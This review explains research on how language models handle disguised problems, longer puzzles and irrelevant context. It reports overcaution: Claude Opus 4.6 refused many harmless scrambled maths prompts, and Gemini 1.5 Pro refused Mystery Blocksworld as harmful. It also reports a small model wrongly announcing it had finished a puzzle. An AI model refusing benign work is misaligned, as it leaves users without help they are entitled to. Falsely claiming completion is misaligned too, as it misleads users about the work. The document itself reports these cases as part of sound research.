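The newest results look very different. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked the plans.

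| Solver | Solved with usual names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the reworded problems, for instance by identifying a box-pushing puzzle from its structure. It recognised four of the eight types of problem, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. But this doesn't explain its robustness, because it solved seven fewer problems after the rewording both on the four types it recognised (97, down from 104) and on the four it never recognised (134, down from 141).

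Not every recent result is as good. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of ordinary delivery problems and 7% of disguised ones. The disguise probably hurt it, but something else must have held it back on the ordinary problems, since the older GPT-5 solved much harder ones in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. A language model graded the plans, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

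### How a reasoning model adapts to new words

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, looked inside QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, as it solved Blocksworld puzzles in 15 invented vocabularies. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names and 35% with the original Mystery words. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the invented vocabularies, although the puzzles were the same.

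QwQ did worst when the new words had a logic of their own, such as opening and closing or planting and harvesting. It did better with largely unrelated words, which suggests that the words' ordinary meanings interfered with the new ones. With random strings, QwQ recognised Blocksworld and reasoned for about 2,000 tokens instead of its usual 15,000 to 20,000. Its training data had probably included a similar version, which would make random strings the most contaminated disguise for this model, even though they have no ordinary meanings to interfere.

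The researchers then measured QwQ's internal activity each time it wrote the name of an action. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, its representations of the same action under different names became more alike. To test whether this helped, they averaged the later representations across vocabularies and inserted them early in the model's reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 points for some vocabularies, but by less on average. Even adding random noise to the early layers helped, which fits the idea that the words' old meanings were interfering.

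They also ran QwQ's reasoning through the ordinary model QwQ was trained from, and that model's representations adapted in nearly the same way. The ordinary model apparently can adapt, but doesn't write the long reasoning that would let it. That would be a gap in performance more than in competence. But the evidence is incomplete, because inserting the adapted representations into the ordinary model brought no noticeable improvement. The ordinary model broke down when working with such long texts.

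### Adding in base 9

Mystery Blocksworld changes only the wording of a problem, so the answer stays the same. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created "counterfactual" variants of 11 familiar tasks. Each variant keeps the original method but changes a rule, so the answer usually changes too. In one, the model had to write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

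The simplest variant was adding two-digit numbers in base 9. Ordinary numbers use base 10, where the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and the only digits are 0 to 8. To add 46 and 27 in base 9:

1. Add the right-hand digits: 6 + 7 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carry: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Write 7.

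In base 9, 46 + 27 = 74. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 46 is 4 × 9 + 6 = 42, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and their sum is 67, which equals 7 × 9 + 4. A model that reverted to base 10 would answer 73.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 all did much worse on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic some scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero. To check whether a model had understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues asked it an easier question, such as which number follows 38 in base 9 (the answer is 40). GPT-4 usually passed these checks. When asked to draw objects upside down, it put a test line in the right place but drew a house and a penguin the usual way up.

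Familiarity explains the models' results across bases better than difficulty does. Numbers tend to be longer in base 9 than in base 10, and longer still in base 8, yet every model did better in base 8 than in base 9. Every model also did better in base 16 than in base 11, although base 16 needs six extra digits. Bases 8 and 16 are both common in computing. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

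Most scores on the altered tasks were still better than guessing, and the models that did best on the original tasks usually did best on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They expected people to manage the altered tasks if given enough time, but did not test this. The four models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

### Probable and improbable answers

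R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave a more general explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Because a language model learns by predicting the next token, they expected it to be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable series of words.

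Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

With a known cipher, only one answer can produce a given message. The first factor on the right is therefore zero for every other answer, and it makes no difference how common the answer is. But if a model applies the cipher imprecisely, several answers remain possible and the model tends to choose the most common one, the same kind of mistake a person makes when reading bad handwriting.

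McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 was far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or the text was common.

Probability can't fully explain how models perform on disguised problems. QwQ did better with unconnected words than with words about gardening, even though the gardening words presumably make more probable text. Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Claude Opus 4.6 still looked for a trick in 78% of its attempts at riddles that no longer had one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 3%, and its accuracy fell much less than Claude's, from 97.8% to 91.1%.

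### Thirteen disguises for competition problems

Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute built the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* in April 2026 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. They disguised each problem in 13 ways, without touching the mathematics:

- **Substitutions:** adding "not not" before words, swapping words for their opposites, or wrapping words in meaningless symbols, with definitions in the prompt for the last two.
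- **Mixtures:** interleaving the problem with another one by line, by word or by character.
- **Reversals:** reversing the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters within each word.
- **Grids:** writing the text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns.

Here is a short question in the last two layouts, with dots for spaces. The first block runs along rows and the second along columns:

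```
What.is.six.
?neves.semit

W.ses?
hsim.n
aixise
t..tev
```

A program confirmed that every disguise was reversible. For every disguise except "not not", which needs no decoding, the prompt also included a plain-English explanation of the disguise and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little, but the third commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer many prompts. The five open-weight models lost up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on some disguises. No model lost much on substitutions. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran along rows and 65% when it ran along columns, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively.

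These figures don't measure reasoning alone, because a model has to do four things to get a point:

score = share of prompts it attempts × share of those it finishes × share of those it decodes correctly × share of those it solves

The benchmark's score combines how often a model attempts a problem with how often its attempts succeed, and Claude's result mostly reflects its refusals. The researchers suspect that Claude's safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate the model. A refusal fails the user, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro refused Mystery Blocksworld as harmful, perhaps because of words such as "attack" and "pain". They left Gemini's score blank, whereas the Toronto team counted Claude's refusals as failures. Neither choice is wrong, but counting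 refusals as failures measures how often users get a correct answer rather than how well the model can solve the problems.

The second factor depends on a limit of about 32,000 tokens, since the researchers counted any answer that reached it as wrong. Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average for the rectangle and solved nothing. Many of its attempts probably reached the limit, though it may have been repeating itself without making progress anyway. The limit matters less for Qwen3-30B on the columns. It averaged 13,000 tokens, so at most about 40% of its attempts could have reached the limit. The rest ended before it, and nearly all of them were wrong.

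Decoding is the biggest problem for the inference. A model that decodes half the problems and solves 90% of those will score 45%, even if its mathematics is as good as ever. The damage was greatest where the disguise broke words into single letters, which a model that reads text in larger chunks is badly placed to reassemble. Where words stayed whole and needed only simple substitutions, even the open-weight models coped fairly well. This suggests that they mostly failed to recover the question. Asking each model for the decoded text alone would settle the matter. (The researchers also put several undisguised problems in one prompt, which avoids decoding altogether.)

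The researchers describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper. It is simple, but copying out a long problem from a grid, letter by letter, would be slow and easy to get wrong.

### Olympiad problems altered by experts

Decoding plays no part in the changes that Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, made to olympiad problems. Mathematicians wrote out the solution to each problem as a short program, so that organisers could produce new versions and calculate the answers, as Apple's researchers had done with school arithmetic. The organisers published these examples of how accuracy changed on single problems:

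| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert changes that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics, new subject | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | No solution any more | 100% | 10% |

The organisers chose these examples to show that the changes can mislead strong models, so the examples don't show the usual drop. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts at each version. If so, some of the drops could be luck. A model with a constant 45% chance of solving a problem has about a one in eight chance of getting at least three fewer right answers in a second set of ten attempts than in the first, and someone picking examples from many comparisons would find several drops of that size.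 The fall from 100% to 10% is much too large to be luck, but in that case the right answer had changed, because the model had to notice that the problem was unanswerable.

The organisers set up the competition to find out whether a model's internal activity can be used to predict which of its correct answers will stay correct after such changes. In their own trial on a small DeepSeek model, a method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

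## Puzzles that grow longer

Disguising a problem changes its wording but not its size, whereas some puzzles can be given more pieces while the rules and the prompt stay the same. Accuracy should decline somewhat as a puzzle grows. The dispute is over how steeply it declined in one well-known study, and why.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step.

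| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty square, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
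| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Most tests compared a reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some tests included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The answer had to be a complete list of moves, which a simulator checked, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

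On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They mostly failed Checker Jumping at 24 moves and River Crossing at 11.

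The reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse, the chains got shorter again, even though most models had plenty of their token allowance left. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution algorithm to the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following a method should take less work than finding one, so the researchers suspected "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as a sign that even reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond the kind of data they were trained on.

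The algorithm experiment is less convincing for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Hanoi algorithm gave the correct moves directly, while the Checker Jumping algorithm was a search that tries each possible move and backs up after a dead end. Following that search by hand can take many more steps than the solution.

### How small errors add up

Because one wrong move ruins the answer, a model needs to get every move right. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

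chance of solving n disks = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move | Success at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% |

A model that is 99.9% accurate on every move would solve the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time and the ten-disk version 36% of the time, even though its ability to apply the method is the same in both cases. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which is why even a small, constant error rate produces a steep fall.

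This fits some of Apple's results. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which would require about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle 3% of the time, and its success rate did collapse at nine disks in Apple's tests.

The positions of the errors fit a constant error rate less well. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would finish the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 on twelve disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves on ten. The error rate was apparently higher on the larger puzzles.

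*BeyondBench* (2025) shows how such a solution can go wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model answering without extended reasoning, made 22 correct moves on the seven-disk puzzle. It then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, kept making invalid moves, and announced at move 63 that it had finished. The full solution takes 127 moves, while 63 is the length of the solution for six disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for a rising error rate. At each step of a repetitive task, a transformer has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones, and it does so slightly imprecisely. These imprecisions add up as the text gets longer, but they do no harm until their total is large enough to tip the model towards a wrong token. If c is the length of the task, then

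accuracy = P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²)

where τ is the threshold, q is the number of plausible ways to go wrong, and each E is a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to c. With q = 2, this simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. Suppose a model gets 99% of tasks with 100 steps right:

| Steps | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
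| Constant error rate | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Accumulating errors, q = 2 | 99% | 68% | 25% |

The second row has the shape of Apple's results, nearly perfect up to a certain size and then rapidly worse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list the first c moves for ten disks. The prompt explained how to find which disk to move by writing the number of the move in binary and finding the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the formula matched the curve well. It also matched most of their seven other tasks, although it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves of this shape, so the match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

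Earlier mistakes may also cause later ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who had Qwen3 models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and errors already in the text caused further errors in models of every size they tested. Turning on the models' reasoning mode removed this second effect.

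Apple's researchers rejected one version of the compounding argument, that long answers fail because they offer many chances for an unlucky random pick of a token. When they ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, it collapsed slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi, at eight disks. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, because a model without randomness can still rank the wrong move first.

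### Was there room for the answer?

Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of which Claude Opus wrote. One objection was that the longest answers exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and about 82,000 for thirteen, so no model could pass with thirteen disks or more.

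This objection was right about the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised version leaves out everything above twelve disks. But most of the models had already collapsed on smaller puzzles, and listing the moves for nine disks takes only about 5,000 tokens. An early version of Lawsen's reply put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse, but that figure was based on the mistaken assumption that models write out the whole list again after every move. Lawsen corrected it after readers pointed out the error.

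In the corrected reply, Lawsen argues that models cut long answers short before they reach their output limit, and cites one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This may well explain some failures. But an answer that stops early should be correct up to that point, and Apple's simulator found wrong moves early in the lists.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops. Limits on answer length therefore can't explain the whole collapse.

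### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen's other main objection was about River Crossing. Apple had used a boat with three seats for all the larger puzzles, but three seats aren't enough for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution.

Apple's revised version drops those puzzles too. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the finding still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. They suggested that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

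Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test on solvable puzzles only, with 10 attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with a two-seat boat, which Apple had used for three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst on puzzles with a three-seat boat and four or especially five pairs, which have few solutions. Apple's fallback argument therefore doesn't hold for this model, which came out at about the same time as the models in Apple's study.

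Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, though. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the puzzle takes no planning once the model has found the pattern. The result does show that Gemini could write out a long list correctly when each step was nearly the same as the last.

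Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, even though the simulator accepted longer ones. The prompt printed in Apple's revised version asks only for a sequence of moves.

### A program in place of a list

For fifteen disks, a full list would have 32,767 moves and take more than 300,000 tokens. Lawsen then asked instead for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got this right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

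Apple's researchers replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the puzzle. They compared this to a pupil wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, which many programming courses include. The programs that Anthropic's models wrote in 2026 for Sokoban and the HexSum maze are better evidence of understanding, because the models could hardly have copied them from a textbook.

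Still, even a memorised program contains the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the program but failed at eight disks when it had to list the moves, so the collapse was mainly a failure to carry out a known method over many steps. This weakness matters wherever a model has to carry out a long series of steps itself, but it is much narrower than an inability to reason.

### One move at a time

If slips in execution are the problem, then checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a scaffold called MAKER that does this for the Tower of Hanoi. Each call to a model receives only the current position and returns one move. The scaffold discards malformed answers and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same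 wrong answer, then

chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 3, about one step in a million goes wrong. A twenty-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the scaffold would solve it about a third of the time. With k = 4, the success rate rises to 99%. In practice, MAKER completed a solution of more than a million steps without error, using relatively small models and no extended reasoning.

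Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not at every step of Checker Jumping. They gave the models a direct strategy, allowed no tools and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. On large Checker Jumping puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got almost every step right but failed a few steps more than half the time, and at those steps more votes only confirmed the wrong answer.

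To fix this, they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this scaffold, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, even on a low reasoning setting. The accuracy of the models Apple tested had collapsed on the same puzzle at 24 moves. GPT-5.2 is newer and also had the strategy and the scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

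### Newer models without a scaffold

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. The models wrote out their solutions, and a program checked them. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Success still dropped sharply as the puzzles got harder, most of all between the third and fourth levels. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it had the best overall score and solved Checker Jumping at higher levels than the other models could.

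Utsho and colleagues interpret abrupt drops in accuracy as a sign of "brittle, heuristic reasoning", assuming that a model with a real method would decline gradually. But the formula they give for compounding errors implies that a model with a perfect method and a small error rate would also decline abruptly. They define the collapse point as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, which doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of model, since even a gradual decline has a steepest part.

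Models can sometimes solve longer problems. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, which also allowed no tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored a specialised planning program. Neither study included models from autumn 2026.

### Notation and format

Asking a model to list a puzzle's moves tests whether it has a method and whether it can write out hundreds of steps without a slip, while asking it for a program tests only whether it has the method. A researcher who sees only a low score on the list can't tell which of the two was missing.

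Small details of notation can decide the result. Pushkin and Abbé looked at the steps that o4-mini and GPT-5.2 kept getting wrong in Checker Jumping and found that the models usually chose a good move and then miscopied the board. The board was a row of letters, R for red and B for blue, and the models sometimes dropped an R from a long run of R's or added an extra B. The Tower of Hanoi has no such runs, because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, but they haven't tested it.

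Format may also explain why nearly every model in the tests by Utsho and colleagues failed Sudoku at every level, even the easiest. The models received the grid as a string of 81 characters and had to return it the same way, so one missing character was enough to fail. Such a failure would be a copying error, much like the lost checkers.

Raju and Netrapalli tested a change of notation on multiplication. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. This labels each digit with its place, which makes it easier to distinguish from the others. With this prompt, Flash multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

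## Irrelevant text and long conversations

In everyday use, much of the text a model reads is unrelated to the question, unlike the moves it lists in a long puzzle. This text might be old files, search results or an hour of chat about something else. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested how much such text matters by making it as meaningless as they could.

### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

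The researchers generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", leaving out any that were common in English. They combined these into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each and put one before each question as a separate message. The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a nonsense passage, twice with each of the ten.

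For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. With N questions,

average change = (1/N) · Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) · Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses

Suppose a test has two questions. The nonsense raises a model's accuracy on one from 50% to 80% and lowers it on the other from 80% to 50%. The changes are +0.3 and −0.3. Their average is zero, so an ordinary benchmark score would show no effect, but the instability is 0.3.

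Luck alone makes instability positive. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its scores in two sets of 20 attempts will typically differ by about 13 points, even with identical prompts. Worst-tail degradation has the same problem, because the worst tenth will include questions on which the model was merely unlucky. To estimate the size of this effect, Zhang and colleagues drew simulated "with" and "without" results from the same runs, all without nonsense, and calculated both measures. They did this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the real figures. This correction reduced GPT-5.5's loss on its worst tenth of GPQA questions from 28.9 points to 12.2.

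The table shows the corrected results in percentage points. The last column gives each model's highest worst-tail degradation on any of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Average change, MMLU-Pro | Instability, MMLU-Pro | Worst-tail degradation, MMLU-Pro | Worst-tail degradation, highest of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
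| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, so the 12.2-point loss on its worst tenth of questions would not show in its overall scores. Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points overall on GPQA but 53.2 on its worst tenth, a drop comparable to going from three correct answers in four to about one in five. That tenth contains only 19 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a second method, which used half the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, found larger losses of 61.7 points for Mistral Large 3 and 15.6 for GPT-5.5.

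Gains and losses didn't always cancel out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points overall on SimpleQA, with an instability of 6.9, so most of its changes there were losses, which an ordinary score would have shown. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA after being given nonsense text, and nobody has explained why.

GPT-5.4 got 22 / 2 + 9 wrong, among other questions. In the published example without nonsense, it first chose "19", then worked out that 11 + 9 is 20 and corrected itself. With nonsense, it chose "19" again, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and didn't correct the mistake. The nonsense therefore didn't cause the wrong first guess. On another question, about which vowel lacks a vertical line of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z without the nonsense and correctly chose E with it.

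### Different questions for different models

The questions that changed for one model were mostly not the ones that changed for another, so a company can't simply find a set of fragile questions and treat them with care. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on average, where 1 would mean that they gained and lost on the same questions. Any two models shared about 8 of their 50 most damaged questions, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73.

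Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either, at least when three language models judged the ambiguity. A model's own uncertainty predicted them slightly better. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that a model got right only some of the time without the nonsense, but it was about as likely to improve as to get worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of irrelevant text: random tokens, real web pages, and a history of 20 unrelated questions with the model's answers. All three made GPT-5.4 unstable, and the question history had the largest average effect. The questions affected by one kind of text overlapped only partly with those affected by another, so a question that seems safe when tested with one kind may still be affected by another.

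Training seems to affect this instability. With small open-weight models, the researchers could read the probability of the right answer directly, avoiding the noise of repeated sampling. Qwen3.5-9B's instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 points after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although its accuracy barely changed. Gemma-4-12B's worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7, but that comparison is less clean because its accuracy also rose by 20 points and so had more room to fall.

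### More padding and more reasoning

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which filler text and even blank space lowered scores. To test whether length matters, they varied their own passages from 10 tokens to 10,000. Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability. For GPT-5.4, the losses in the worst tail kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 they levelled off after 100.

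Adding more nonsense also changed which questions GPT-5.4 did worse on. The changes in its performance on each question with 10 tokens of nonsense correlated fairly well with the changes with 100 tokens (0.59), but hardly at all with the changes with 10,000 (0.08).

Reasoning helped much more than shortening the text would have. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning sharply reduced its instability and worst-tail losses, bringing it nearly level with GPT-5.5. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA (11.8 to 7.6), where success depends on whether the model remembers a fact. Going from medium to high reasoning did not further reduce worst-tail losses for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made almost no arithmetic mistakes, but it still sometimes answered a question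 other than the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

The models' reasoning settings limit what the main results can show. Six of the eight models in the table ran with no reasoning, and the other two ran at their lowest setting because their reasoning can't be turned off. The prompt also asked for an answer with a brief explanation, which probably encouraged models to choose an option before working out the answer, as GPT-5.4 did with its "19". Someone who uses a reasoning model at its normal setting should expect much less instability. The study included no Claude models and nothing released after July 2026.

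### Several problems in one prompt

Reasoning produces a lot of text, which could itself become a distraction. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, the source of the 13 disguises for competition problems, tests this in a separate experiment. The researchers put several unrelated AIME problems, undisguised, into a single prompt and asked the model to solve them in order. They scored only the last answer. By the time the model reached the last problem, the context contained its solutions to the earlier ones, which were of no use for solving it.

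All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of problems before it grew. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were less affected. Because of the cost, the researchers tested those three only on single problems and on sequences of four.

The researchers call the cause "attention dilution". When a transformer writes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. In some open-weight models, the researchers found that the first three problems and their solutions received between 10% and 16.5% of the weight while the model was solving the fourth.

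That share of attention is low for the amount of earlier text. If the four problems and their solutions are about equally long, the first three make up 86% of the text, on average, while the model writes the fourth solution. So the models mostly ignored the earlier material. The remaining attention may still reduce accuracy, but measuring it doesn't show that it does. A better test would block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovered.

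There are other possible causes. Each sequence of problems had to fit into 128,000 tokens, and any answer that hit the limit counted as wrong, so a model that wrote too much on the early problems could have run out of tokens on the later ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Rodionov and colleagues, which found that long irrelevant text makes models write shorter chains of reasoning. A model that has already solved three problems might therefore write less reasoning for the fourth.

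The researchers argue that future models need a way to clear their working text between steps. A scaffold can already do this from outside the model, as MAKER did on the Tower of Hanoi by leaving the long history of moves out of each call. The argument that attention itself is at fault is less convincing, because frontier models get better results and are probably transformers too, though their makers publish few details.

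### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, earlier text is usually relevant but incomplete. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a user explains a task bit by bit. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of the year's outstanding papers.

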